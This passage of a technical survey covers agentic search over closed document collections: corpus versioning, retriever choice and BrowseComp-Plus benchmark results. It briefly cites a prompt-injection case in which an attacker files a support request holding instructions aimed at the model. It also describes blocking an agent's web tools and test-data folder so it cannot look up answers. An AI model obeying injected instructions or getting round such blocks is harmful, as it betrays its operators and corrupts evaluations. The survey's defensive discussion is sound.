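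Accuracy also dropped in later tests, but not by the same amount. In *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search*, Zhuang, Ni and colleagues (2026) ran a direct agent on GPT-5.4 nano and enlarged the collection to a million documents. Accuracy fell from 71 to 60 percent, much less than in the original study, although 33 of the 100 runs ran out of time. The studies differ in model, harness, limits and added documents, and none of them shows which of these differences matters most.

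The number of documents also does not predict difficulty well. The Wikipedia collection that Li and colleagues used has 21 million passages of 100 words, about four times as many words as the original BrowseComp-Plus collection, yet their Claude agent averaged 83 percent on questions about it. It probably helps that these questions often contain a name that grep can find at once, whereas BrowseComp-Plus questions tend to describe things without naming them.

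The usual remedy is to bring back the index for the first step. In Zhuang and colleagues' system, the agent queries a keyword index, which copies up to 1,000 documents per query into a working folder. The agent then runs its commands only inside that folder. On GPT-5.4 mini, this matched the direct agent's 78 percent at about a quarter of the cost. *DR-DCI* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the original one, builds a similar system and tests it on collections of up to 10 million documents. As the collection grew a hundredfold, correct answers fell from 80 to 70 out of 100, and the folder never held more than about 1,400 documents.

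Lu and colleagues also tested how much the agent benefits from being able to keep adding to the folder. When it had to choose all its documents at the start, it got 79 of 100 questions right, against 82 when it could fetch more along the way. A difference of three questions is too small to mean much, but the agent with the fixed folder needed more than twice as many tool calls. Preventing the agent from searching across documents within the folder lowered the score much more, from 82 to 40.

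Even these systems may perform worse as the corpus grows. Zhuang and colleagues found no loss at a million documents with the simpler version of their system. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) reports that the same version fell from 77 to 69 percent at a million documents, and suggests that the articles added in its test were longer and so produced more chance matches. A team that adopts this kind of search would do well to test it on documents like its own.

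Kim and colleagues keep the index throughout and let the agent compose commands that run on it. The agent builds sets of documents by requiring or excluding certain words, then combines the sets. It sees only how many documents each set contains until it asks to read some. Accuracy stayed between 70 and 74 percent as the collection grew from 100,000 to 800,000 documents. A model can therefore have fine control over a search without scanning every file.

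### Limits on the loop

An operator who gives the model this much control can still limit how the model uses it. Mishra and colleagues describe an agent that picks each action from a set that includes STOP, in a loop of at most T_max steps. A budget lowers T_max or sets a similar cap in tokens, time or money. A tool list removes actions from the set. A stopping rule forbids STOP for a while or forces it. An operator can tighten or loosen any of these limits without changing the corpus.

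A smaller search budget makes a system faster and cheaper but less accurate. T-Search's average recall drops from 56 percent to roughly 47 percent when it gets one round instead of five. Search-R1 had a very small budget in the comparison by Tsymboi and colleagues. It could search four times and got three passages each time, so it could see at most twelve. It found 9 percent of the evidence for the English BrowseComp-Plus questions. The budget is probably not the only reason for this low recall, since Search-R1 had also trained on easier questions.

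Li and colleagues measured how the choice of tools affects an agent's results. With only grep and a command for reading files, their GPT-5.4 nano agent answered 61 of 100 questions correctly, at about 3.6 cents per question. With the full command line, it answered 73 correctly, at about 10 cents per question. The restricted agent made about as many tool calls as the agent with the embedding retriever but answered 16 more questions correctly.

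Limiting an agent's tools can also help keep it within the corpus. Claude Code, the Anthropic program that ran the Sonnet agent, comes with tools for searching the web and fetching pages. Li and colleagues turned both off and blocked the folder that held the test data so that the agent could not look up the answers. A general command line can do many things besides search, so an operator who gives one to a model has to block the routes out of the corpus one by one.

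Stopping rules are harder to get right, because a program cannot easily determine whether a search is complete. T-Search's harness rejects an early ranking when too many parts of the question are still open, but it relies on the model's own list of those parts. A model that wrongly marks a part as covered will pass the check.

None of these limits determines which documents the model will read. In T-Search, if every passage were the full 512 tokens, each round's search allowance would cover about 48 passages, or about 240 over five rounds. One of its test collections has 2.7 million passages. The operator can estimate in advance how many passages a run could read, but not which ones, because that depends on queries the model has not yet written.

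## What makes a corpus closed?

The operator of a closed corpus can say which documents a model could have read, however freely the model searches. People also use "closed" to describe several other properties, and a corpus can have some of them without the rest.

### Six properties

Someone who calls a corpus closed might mean any of these:

1. Someone can list its members.
2. The operator decides what goes in.
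3. The contents stay the same from one query to the next.
4. Someone has checked the documents for quality.
5. Outsiders cannot write into it.
6. Outsiders cannot see the queries.

A closed corpus needs only the list and the operator's control over additions. It becomes a versioned corpus if the operator also gives each state an identifier and can restore it. Quality checks, protection from outside writers and private queries are worth having, but a corpus can be closed without them.

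The table gives typical answers for seven kinds of corpus. A commit is a saved state of all the files in a code repository.

| Corpus | Can someone list it? | Does the operator control additions? | Does it stay the same between queries? | Has someone vetted it? | Is it closed to outside writers? | Are the queries private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia snapshot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, by volunteers | Only since the copy | Yes, on the operator's own machines |
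| ClueWeb22 in DeepResearchGym | Yes | The host does | Yes | Partly, by automatic filters | Only since the crawl | The host receives them, but doesn't log them by default |
| Benchmark corpus scraped from the web, such as BrowseComp-Plus | Yes | Yes | Yes | For relevance more than truth | Only since the crawl | Yes, on the operator's own machines |
| Code repository at one commit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often, by code review | Only since the commit | Yes, on the operator's own machines |
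| Company's live document store or mailbox | Only at a given moment | Documents mostly, mail no | No | Rarely | Documents mostly, mail no | Depends on who hosts the search |
| Licensed legal or medical database | The provider can | No, the provider does | No | Yes, by editors | Mostly | No, the provider receives them |
| Commercial web-search service | No | No | No | Only by spam filters and ranking | No | No, the service receives them |

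### Frozen does not mean vetted

Freezing a corpus keeps out anything outsiders write afterwards but preserves what they had already written. If a vandal changes a birthplace in a Wikipedia article and an editor corrects it ten minutes later, a snapshot of the site taken between the two edits will contain the error for as long as anyone uses it.

The same is true of much larger collections. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho et al., 2025) provides a free search service for testing systems that write research reports. One of its corpora is the English part of ClueWeb22-B, about 87 million web pages collected in 2022. ClueWeb22's creators sampled pages using a commercial search engine's estimate of how likely each was to satisfy a search, and filtered out spam and low-quality pages. This favours popular pages, which can still be wrong, and nobody could have checked all 87 million for accuracy.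 The service also offers more than 180 million documents from a late-2024 crawl, which Ning and colleagues describe as more recent but noisier.

Researchers can download ClueWeb22-B after signing a licence agreement, so an outsider can check whether it contains a given page. The service has one function for searching and another for fetching a page's text as the crawler saved it. If a report cites a page that has since changed or disappeared, a reader can still get the text the system had.

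The tested systems covered topics at least as well with a frozen corpus as with commercial search. Ning and colleagues gave each system 1,000 questions, once with its usual commercial search and once with the frozen corpus, and had a language model check how many key points each report covered. GPT-Researcher, an open-source report writer, covered 60.6 percent with commercial search and 64.7 percent with the frozen corpus. OpenDeepSearch, an academic system, went from 32.9 to 42.8 percent. However, the key points came from ClueWeb22 pages that people had clicked on when searching for these questions, which gives the frozen corpus an advantage. The test also couldn't measure how much worse coverage is when a 2022 crawl is used for questions about later events.

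### Private does not mean fixed

A company's own documents change all day, which makes it less clear that they form a closed corpus. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes two ways to connect ChatGPT to a company's files. Ordinary apps fetch data from the source at the time of the request and keep no lasting copy in a search index. "Sync apps" build an index and update it every hour, reprocessing changed files and removing deleted files and those the user may no longer open.

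The accessible set, meaning the documents the system could have reached, depends on the time of the query and on who is asking. Two employees who ask the same question at the same time may search different collections. To show later what one of them could have found, the company would need the files and permissions as they were at that time. Removing a file promptly when someone loses access to it protects confidentiality, but it also means that the current index can't be used to establish what was accessible earlier.

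A mailbox is private too, but anyone who knows the address can add to it. OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations*, a guide to connecting models to outside data, gives the example of a customer-support system in which an attacker files a request containing instructions aimed at the model. The company owns the database and can list every message in it, but strangers wrote many of those messages.

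Licensed databases are usually better vetted than either, because the provider pays editors to select and check the material. But the provider decides when to add or correct an entry, and a customer who can only search the database cannot list or restore last month's contents.

Query privacy is also separate from whether a corpus is closed. Google Cloud's *Web Grounding for Enterprise*, offered to regulated industries such as finance and healthcare, searches a subset of Google's web index without logging customer data. It protects customers' queries but gives them no control over what the index contains. DeepResearchGym uses a fixed, public corpus, but queries go to someone else's server unless researchers run the system themselves.

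### How to pin a version

Pinning a version means recording enough about a search system that someone can restore it exactly. An operator can start with the documents by keeping a *manifest*, a file with one line for each document that gives its identifier and hash.

A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing a single comma produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. Anyone with a copy of a document can compute its hash and check whether the manifest contains it. Hashing the manifest itself gives one identifier for the whole collection. Git, which most software developers use to track changes, works in much the same way, so a commit identifier specifies the exact contents of every file in a repository.

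But the same documents can produce different search results if the software around them changes. A complete version therefore has six parts:

V = (M, x, c, e, i, r)

Here M is the manifest, x the program that extracts text from the files, c the rules for cutting text into passages (chunking), e the embedding model, i the index, and r the ranking settings, such as the number of results and any preference for recent documents. A new extraction program might pick up a footnote in a PDF that the old one missed. New chunking might separate a rule from its exception, so that a search finds one without the other.

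Comparing a query with every vector in a large index takes too long, so many systems search approximately and miss some of the closest matches. DeepResearchGym uses DiskANN, which links similar vectors in a graph and follows the links, keeping a list of the best L candidates as it goes. Ning and colleagues found that it returned 90.0 percent of the ten documents whose vectors were closest with L = 100, and 95.4 percent with L = 500.

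The ranking score barely changed, from 39.40 to 39.55, so someone who cares only about quality could ignore the setting, but it matters if a search must return the same ten documents each time. By default, the service sets L to five times the number of results requested. Asking for 20 results instead of ten therefore raises L from 50 to 100, which could change even the first ten. Building such a graph also usually involves random choices, so it is safer to save the finished index than to rebuild it.

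### Two changes, worked through

Suppose a shop has a corpus of three documents. On 1 June it cuts the return period for laptops from 30 days to 14 and edits the returns policy. The manifests before and after might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Document | Hash in version 1 | Hash in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns policy | a41f | 7c09 |
| Warranty terms | 5be2 | 5be2 |
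| Delivery times | d880 | d880 |

Suppose a customer complains that the shop's assistant promised a 30-day return period in May. An auditor can see from the manifests that only the returns policy changed, restore both versions of it, and confirm that the answer was right when the assistant gave it.

Editing one document can also affect the results for the others. If the new returns policy no longer contains the word "refund", that word becomes rarer in the corpus, so BM25 gives it more weight in every other document that contains it. The other documents' embedding scores would stay the same, though one could still move up if the edited document dropped in the ranking.

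On 1 July the shop installs a new embedding model without changing its documents. A customer asks, "Can I send back a laptop after opening it?" The retriever returns only the top-ranked passage. Each embedding has two numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

With the old model, the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6), the returns passage is (0.6, 0.8) and the warranty passage is (1, 0). The inner products are:

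- Returns: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- Warranty: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80

The assistant reads the returns policy. With the new model, the question becomes (0.6, 0.8), the returns passage (1, 0) and the warranty passage (0.8, 0.6):

- Returns: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60
- Warranty: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

The assistant now reads that opening a laptop's case voids the warranty, and may tell the customer that a return is impossible. The June and July manifests are identical, so an auditor with only the manifests would find no difference between the two systems.

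To restore the June system, the shop would need the old embedding model as well as the old vectors. Vectors from different models are not comparable, so the shop has to use the old model to turn each new question into a vector. If it rented that model from a company that has since withdrawn it, the shop can no longer search the old index with new questions. DeepResearchGym avoids this problem by using a publicly available embedding model and publishing the code to run everything locally.

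### What web-search services show their customers

Many developers don't run a search system. They turn on a web-search tool that the model's provider hosts, and the provider's documentation determines what they can see. OpenAI and Google describe the fields returned with an answer, as does Anthropic's *Web search tool*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, hosts models in a service called Bedrock, and its equivalent page is *Web Search*. Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* cover a similar tool for business customers.

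| Service | Search queries | Page addresses | Page text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usually | Every page consulted, on request | None documented |
| Anthropic | Yes | Every result, with its title and date of last update | Encrypted, apart from quotations of up to 150 characters |
| Google | Yes | Cited pages | None documented |
| AWS | Not in the audit log | Cited pages, with the answer | Not in the audit log |
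| Microsoft | A link to Bing's results page | Cited pages | Only after a language model has summarised it |

OpenAI warns that the list of pages consulted is often longer than the list of citations. A developer who saves only the citations will miss some of what the model used. Anthropic returns the page text in a form that the developer can store and send back in the next request but cannot read. In newer versions of its tool, the model can write code that filters the results before reading them, so the list of results may include material the model never saw.

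AWS's *Monitor Web Search* describes an audit log that customers have to switch on. The log records who searched and when, and counts how many pages came from Amazon's stored copies and how many from the live web. It deliberately leaves out the query text, the addresses and the results. The page counts became important in August 2026, when customers could start allowing the tool to fetch live pages, according to AWS's *Launching External Web Access for Web Search on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). An operator who wants to stay within the stored copies can use the log to confirm that no live pages were fetched, but if one was, the log won't show its address.

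The contracts also limit what customers may keep. Microsoft lets them store results only as part of their own work and as far as copyright law allows. They may not use the results to build a substitute for the service, such as a database of results. Microsoft also forbids using the output to evaluate any AI model, which might rule out some audits. AWS forbids bulk storage of content from search results. These rules can change, as they did in April 2026, when Google Cloud widened the rights to copy and store results for one of its products.

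Microsoft says its newer, limited-access service, Web IQ, returns structured results directly to the developer. Hosted search can therefore show developers more than most of these tools do.

### Why their rankings cannot be pinned

Even if developers could save every page, they would know only what the service returned. To pin the version, they would also need the manifest, the index and the ranking settings, and none of the five services documents a way to get these or keep them from changing. Anthropic releases dated versions of its tool, such as one from March 2026, but these fix how the tool behaves, not which pages it searches.

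Restricting a web search doesn't close its corpus. OpenAI's web search tool lets developers limit results to as many as 100 domains, but the owners of those sites can still add and change pages. Developers can also stop the tool from fetching live pages, so that it uses only stored ones. This makes the corpus less open, but OpenAI can still update the stored pages, and its documentation describes no way to choose an earlier state.

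If a developer sends the same query in March and in April and gets different results, the developer cannot tell whether a page changed, the provider added new pages, or its engineers adjusted the ranking. Results can also depend on the user's location, since Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* lets developers tailor results to it. Even identical results would not rule out a change, because it could have affected only pages further down the list.

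Ning and colleagues give this instability as a main reason for building their own service, although they don't measure how fast commercial rankings change. Their service also shows that tens of millions of web pages can be pinned. A commercial provider could publish dated versions of its index and keep the old ones running, but this would be expensive, and many customers use web search because they want the latest pages.

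### When the operator has to delete something

Keeping every old version can conflict with the law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in many situations, to have personal data erased. An organisation normally has one month to respond. If a former employee asks a company to erase a complaint that names her, and the company has no legal ground for keeping it, the company has to remove it from every older version as well as from today's index. It also has to deal with the extracted passages, any search logs that quote the complaint, and the passages' vectors, which can reveal much of the original text.

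Once the company has removed a document, nobody can restore the older versions of the corpus exactly. The company can still record in each manifest that it removed the document, when, and on what grounds. An auditor would then know that the restored corpus lacks one document that the system could once have read. Without that record, the auditor might wrongly conclude that the system never had access to the document.

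If a document is short and predictable, someone could guess its text, compute the hash and see whether it matches the one in that line. To prevent this, an operator can add a secret random value to each document before hashing it, and destroy the value when deleting the document. But then an auditor who later has a copy of the complaint can't check whether it was the one in the corpus.

Corrections are easier because the operator can often keep the old text. If a medical guideline gives the wrong dose, the system should stop retrieving it at once, but investigators may need it to explain earlier answers. The operator can move the old text to an archive that auditors can open but the search tool cannot. This can also work for some personal data, since the regulation allows organisations to keep data they need for legal claims or to meet a legal duty.

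Deletion is hardest when other people have copies. An operator can encrypt each document in its backups with a separate key and destroy the key on request, which makes every encrypted copy of that document unreadable at once. That doesn't help with a public corpus such as ClueWeb22-B, which researchers can download and keep on their own machines.

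## What happens to accuracy when only one of the two changes?

With a fixed corpus, researchers can change who writes the queries and nothing else. Changing only the corpus is harder because a web-search service comes with its own retriever, so the evidence is uneven. On hard questions over a fixed corpus, a strong model writing its own queries finds far more than a single search with the original question. Whether the same model does better with a closed corpus or with the web has depended on which retriever searched the closed corpus.

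### A benchmark with a fixed corpus

BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark in several of the experiments above, is based on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI designed to be hard to answer by browsing. One question asks for a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, including one who was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another who holds a PhD. Each clue fits many publications, and only the combination identifies *The Fundamentals of Bread Making*.

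Chen, Ma and colleagues built a closed corpus for these questions in *BrowseComp-Plus*, a paper for the 2026 ACL conference. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer, and had it search the web for pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages, marking the text that supported each clue and looking for better pages where the evidence fell short. Only 830 questions remained. The team dropped the others because o3 found no usable evidence, a page could not be downloaded, or the students could not confirm that the pages led to the answer.

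A corpus with only the right pages would be too easy to search, so the team added distractors, pages that look relevant but don't support the answer. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the team collected up to 100 Google results for each query. The finished corpus has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents and 76 distractors per question.

In the main tests, each search returns five documents, and the agent sees only the first 512 tokens of each. A language model marks the final answer against the reference answer. An evidence document counts toward recall if any of the agent's searches returned it. When GPT-4.1 received all the evidence at once, it answered 93.49 percent of the questions correctly, so most of the difficulty lies in finding the evidence.

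### The same corpus with different queries

The simplest fixed pipeline sends the whole question to the retriever once. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an Alibaba embedding model, as the retriever, the top five results contained 14.5 percent of the evidence. When GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, wrote its own queries for the same retriever, it found 78.98 percent.

That comparison favors GPT-5, which searched 21.74 times per question on average. At five results per search, it received about 109 results, while the single search returned only five. A fairer comparison uses the single search's top 100 results, which contain 47.7 percent of the evidence. That still leaves a gap of about 31 percentage points that the number of results cannot explain.

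The table shows the same comparison for BM25 and for gpt-oss-20B, a small open model that OpenAI also released in 2025. The number of results is five times the average number of searches, except for the single search.

| Who writes the queries | Retriever | Searches | Results | Evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program (the full question) | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 1 | 100 | 47.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 23.87 | About 119 | 49.3% |
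| GPT-5 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 21.74 | About 109 | 79.0% |
| Program (the full question) | BM25 | 1 | 100 | 4.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | BM25 | 26.87 | About 134 | 32.0% |
| GPT-5 | BM25 | 23.23 | About 116 | 61.7% |

With the embedding retriever, even the top 1,000 results from the single search contain slightly less of the evidence (76.7 percent) than GPT-5 found in about 109 results. With BM25, the top 1,000 contain only 13.7 percent.

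But letting a model write the queries is not enough by itself. With the embedding retriever, gpt-oss-20B found hardly more than the single search did. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) later ran the same model with newer software. The model searched about 30 times per question and found 57.0 percent, better but still far below GPT-5.

A 32-billion-parameter version of Search-R1, trained on easier questions, did worse than the fixed program. It searched 1.69 times on average, received about eight results, and found 10.2 percent of the evidence, while the top five results for the unedited question contain 14.5 percent. In 2025, some models were much better than others at using query autonomy to search well.

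### What the equal budget leaves open

Matching the number of results removes the most obvious unfairness from the comparison, but other differences remain.

The most important caveat is that the fixed program is very simple. The questions average 132 tokens and pack several clues together, which makes them poor queries. A better fixed program could have a model split each question into short queries and send them all at once, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one. The 31-point gap therefore combines the benefit of shorter queries with the benefit of choosing each query based on earlier results, and only the second requires an agent.

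Unlike the fixed program, GPT-5 can also use its parametric knowledge when searching. If it recognises the publication from the clues, it can search for the title directly and find the evidence in one step.

The budget is equal only on average, because an agent can stop early on an easy question and use more searches on a hard one, while the single search returns 100 results for every question. The agent therefore has to decide when to stop, which is a different skill from writing good queries.

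However, GPT-5's advantage per document is probably larger than the table suggests, because an agent's searches often return some of the same documents again. A single search returns 100 different documents, whereas GPT-5 probably saw far fewer than 109 distinct ones.

The BM25 rows warrant more caution than the others. In the increase from 4.7 to 61.7 percent, the baseline may be low partly because the BM25 settings in these tests suited short passages, while the documents average more than 5,000 words.

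### Ordinary questions and better pipelines

A carefully built fixed pipeline can match or beat an agent on the questions people typically ask a company's search system, which are unlike the one about bread. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on four fixed collections covering finance, general knowledge, fact-checking and English grammar. A typical question had between one and three relevant documents.

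In the test of query rewriting, the pipeline always applied HyDE, which searches with an imaginary answer, while the agent could decide whether and how to rewrite the question. The agent's average ranking score was 55.6, against 52.8 for the pipeline and 50.3 for the question as written. Most of the agent's lead over the pipeline came from Natural Questions, where it scored 51.7 and the pipeline scored 43.9. On the finance and grammar collections, the question as written scored higher than both.

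The pipeline scored higher than the agent when it could use a *reranker*, a model that reads each retrieved passage alongside the question and reorders the list. The pipeline reranked its top 20 results, while the agent could search again if it judged its results inadequate. On the two smaller collections, the pipeline scored 49.5, a plain search 45.5, and the agent 43.9. The agent searched again in only 10 percent of cases, and when it did, 53 percent of the documents were the same as before.

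Ferrazzi and colleagues also tested whether each system could recognise when to search, using equal numbers of questions that did and didn't belong to the collection. The agent was slightly better on finance and grammar but much worse on fact-checking. Its reported recall of 49.3 percent on fact-checking implies that it failed to search for about half of the claims it should have looked up, which contradicts the researchers' explanation that it searched unnecessarily.

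Across the collections, the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens as the pipeline, 1.9 times as many output tokens, and 1.5 times as much time. For a service that mostly answers one-step questions, that is a lot of extra computation and time for an average gain of 2.8 points in ranking.

The reranking result is weaker evidence against agents than it looks, because an agent's retriever can include a reranker too. Meng and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a reranker that reordered the top 50 BM25 passages for each of its queries. The model's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 57.2 to 68.9 percent, and it needed fewer searches. Ferrazzi and colleagues themselves suggest combining agents with reranking.

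Splitting questions into parts doesn't always help either. *Agent-Orchestrated Adaptive RAG* (Maharjan, Kaur and Molyet, 2026) tested this in a small study with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The study measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, averaged over the questions. Splitting raised this score from 0.56 to 0.72 on 80 documents about running software systems. It lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.10 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that chain several facts together, which is the kind splitting is supposed to help with. Having the model criticise and redo its answers lowered the overall score on both collections and made the MuSiQue answers take six times as long.

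### Workflow and agent on the open web

A clean test of query autonomy on the open web is harder to find. *Watching, Reasoning and Searching* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close with VideoDR, a benchmark of 500 questions that each require both a video and a web search. In one example, the model must identify a museum from the footage and then find the catalogue number of the recommended exhibit nearest the entrance.

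Each model ran in two arrangements. In the "workflow", the model first writes notes on the video and then searches using only those notes. In the "agentic" arrangement, one model receives the video itself and does everything in a single loop. In both arrangements, the model cannot watch the video again once the research starts.

| Model | Workflow | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.8% | 53.6% |
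| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31.6% | 33.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 17.8% | 21.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 16.0% | 15.4% |

Most of these differences are tiny. GPT-5.4 got two more questions right as an agent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got nine more. But the Gemini agent used about two and a half times as many tokens and nearly twice as much time, while the GPT-5.4 agent used slightly less of both.

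The test also doesn't isolate query autonomy, because the workflow is not a fixed pipeline in the sense used here. Its model reads the results, reflects on them and writes the next query, as the agent does. The main difference is that the agent has the video while it searches, whereas the workflow's model has only notes about it. Liu and colleagues think the notes help by keeping the original clues available to the model, while an agent can lose track of them after a few misleading web pages. On the hardest questions, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse as an agent (30.0 against 32.3 percent). This fits their explanation, but the difference is only five questions.

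A cleaner test would give two systems the same written questions and the same web-search service, but let only one revise its queries after seeing results.

### The same agent with a different corpus

BrowseComp-Plus also reports GPT-5's accuracy with a closed corpus and with the web. GPT-5 answered 70.12 percent of the questions correctly when it searched the closed corpus with the embedding retriever, and it scored 59.9 percent with Google's search service. Because the retriever changed along with the corpus, the ten-point difference may not be due to closing the corpus alone.

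But GPT-5 scored 55.90 percent on the same closed corpus with BM25, four points less than with Google. Both closed-corpus tests used the same model and documents, so the retriever alone determined whether GPT-5 scored higher or lower than it did with Google. Google uses a third retriever, and nobody outside Google can run it on the 100,195 documents to separate its effect from that of the corpus.

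The closed corpus also had the advantage of containing evidence for every question, among 100,195 documents instead of billions. Chen and colleagues started from the answers, collected pages that supported them, and dropped the questions for which they couldn't find enough. An operator who closes a collection of company manuals can't guarantee the same coverage, because nobody knows in advance what people will ask.

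The same problems affect *SAGE*, a benchmark of 1,200 questions about scientific papers. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran DR Tulu, an open research agent from the institute AI2, first with web search and then with a closed corpus of roughly 50,000 papers per field. In half of the questions, the agent must find one particular paper from details such as its venue, a result in one of its figures, and the references it shares with another paper. DR Tulu found 42.0 percent of these papers with web search. On the closed corpus it found between 38.7 and 81.2 percent, depending on the retriever and on whether each search returned five results or ten. Hu and colleagues had put every target paper into the corpus, so higher accuracy was expected there, but with the weakest retriever the agent did worse than on the web.

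The comparison by Ning and colleagues between commercial search and a frozen web crawl has both problems as well.

Chen and colleagues kept the retrievers the same but enlarged the corpus to 9.8 million documents by adding millions of pages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Search-R1's accuracy fell from 10.36 to 8.33 percent with the embedding retriever and rose from 3.86 to 4.72 percent with BM25. Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger collection gave BM25 better estimates of how rare each word is. The enlarged corpus is still closed, so the experiment measures the effect of size, not openness. It would also be more informative with a stronger agent than Search-R1.

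*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much BrowseComp-Plus depends on its custom-made corpus. The team tried to move its questions to ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that NVIDIA assembled for training language models, without these questions in mind. AI agents looked for documents to support every clue, other agents looked for rival answers, and a person reviewed the results. Only 80 of the 830 questions could be moved, and the team had to change 43 of those, for example by dropping a clue that no document supported.

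ClimbMix may still contain answers to some of the other 750 questions, since the checks were strict and the agents searched with BM25, which may have missed some documents. Even so, the agents found complete, confirmed support for fewer than one in ten BrowseComp-Plus questions in a collection about 5,500 times as large as the BrowseComp-Plus corpus. A closed corpus may leave out documents that a question needs, and a benchmark whose corpus is built around known answers cannot measure that risk.

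### The retriever as a third variable

The choice of retriever changed the outcome of both comparisons with the web, so it deserves the same attention as the query writer and the corpus. Which retriever works better also depends on the query writer. The embedding retriever finds about ten times as much evidence as BM25 in the top 100 when the query is the full BrowseComp-Plus question, but BM25 can be the better choice when an agent writes the queries.

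Meng and colleagues tested this with five retrievers. The agent, gpt-oss-20b throughout, searched the BrowseComp-Plus corpus both as whole documents and as 2.8 million passages of at most 250 words. The table shows the agent's accuracy with three of the retrievers. ColBERTv2 is an embedding retriever that keeps a separate vector for each token instead of one for the whole text.

| Retriever | Whole documents | Passages |
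|---|---|---|
| BM25, default settings | 25.9% | 57.2% |
| BM25, tuned for these documents | 50.6% | Not reported |
| ColBERTv2 | 48.1% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 42.1% | 41.7% |

BM25 came last on whole documents but first on passages. Its b setting controls how heavily it penalises long texts, and the default of 0.4 was too low for documents this long. Raising b to 1, along with a second setting that controls how much repeated words count, nearly doubled the agent's accuracy, to 50.6 percent. Meng and colleagues chose these values using the test questions, so that figure is somewhat optimistic. But values that other researchers had found for a different collection still gave 44.3 percent, slightly more than the embedding retriever.

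BM25 does well here because agents write queries as strings of keywords. For example, one query from gpt-oss-20b was `"61,880" football attendance`. Keyword search is well suited to exact numbers like this one. Embedding models learn mostly from questions in ordinary sentences, so they handle strings of keywords poorly.

To check this explanation, Meng and colleagues had a model turn each of the agent's queries into a question before the search. Given only the query, the model produced "What is the football attendance number 61,880?", which doesn't ask for what the agent was trying to find. When it could also read the agent's latest reasoning, it produced "What football match had an attendance of 61,880?" Rewriting with the reasoning raised accuracy from 41.7 to 45.9 percent with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and lowered it from 57.2 to 55.7 percent with BM25. The wording therefore accounts for some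 of the gap between the retrievers, but about ten points remained.

Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with a different agent and corpus. Their agent, DR Tulu, also wrote mostly keyword queries. When each search returned five results, it found 75.8 percent of the target papers with BM25 and 46.9 percent with the better of two embedding retrievers. On open-ended questions, which ask for a range of background reading, the two retrievers were about equal (25.5 and 26.0 percent), so BM25's advantage seems limited to searches for something specific.

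A retriever can also affect what the agent asks next. In one of the SAGE runs, the agent was looking for a paper that used physics-informed heuristics, and the embedding retriever returned papers with "physics-informed" in their titles. The agent then emphasized that phrase more in its next queries, which brought back more of the wrong papers. With BM25, similar queries did not lead the search away from the target paper. In agentic search, changing the retriever therefore also changes the later queries, even if the model is the same, which doesn't happen in a fixed pipeline.

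These findings weaken two of the comparisons above. GPT-5 scored 55.90 percent with BM25 using whole documents and the default settings, so a better-tuned BM25 might have beaten Google too. An operator who replaces a fixed pipeline with an agent but keeps the old retriever may also underestimate the agent, because a retriever that suited people's questions may not suit the agent's keyword queries.

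### Newer models on the same corpus and larger ones

The GPT-5 scores date from 2025, and newer systems answer nearly all of the benchmark's questions correctly. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham et al., November 2026) reported that GPT-5.4 answered 94.94 percent of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly and found 94.47 percent of the evidence. The CORE harness retrieves passages with an embedding model, reranks them, and gives the agent only the most relevant snippet from each. The agent can ask for more of the surrounding text, and the harness leaves out snippets the agent has already seen.

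GPT-5.4 scored 84.70 and 91.45 percent in two other harnesses that used the same corpus and embedding index. The model wrote its own queries in all three, so up to ten points depended on how the harness ranked and presented the results. The harness can affect accuracy even more when its limits don't suit the model. When Meng and colleagues limited GPT-5.2 to 100 steps, it hit the limit on 354 of the 830 questions. It had found 74.7 percent of the evidence but scored only 45.1 percent, because unfinished runs counted as wrong.

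With the CORE harness, GPT-5.4 was much less accurate on larger collections. It correctly answered 51.29 percent of 232 questions on 6 million Wikipedia articles and 68.42 percent of 57 questions on ClimbMix. Size cannot be the only reason, since ClimbMix is about 90 times as large as the Wikipedia collection and the score on it was higher. The questions also differ between the collections, so these results don't isolate the effect of the corpus. CORE's 12-point lead over the next-best harness on ClimbMix amounts to only seven questions.

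Recall is also a less reliable guide to whether an agent has found what it needs on ClimbMix than on BrowseComp-Plus, where evidence is scarcer. Many ClimbMix documents repeat the same facts, and an agent needs only one of them. GPT-5.4 found only 20.44 percent of the relevant documents on ClimbMix but answered more than two-thirds of the questions.

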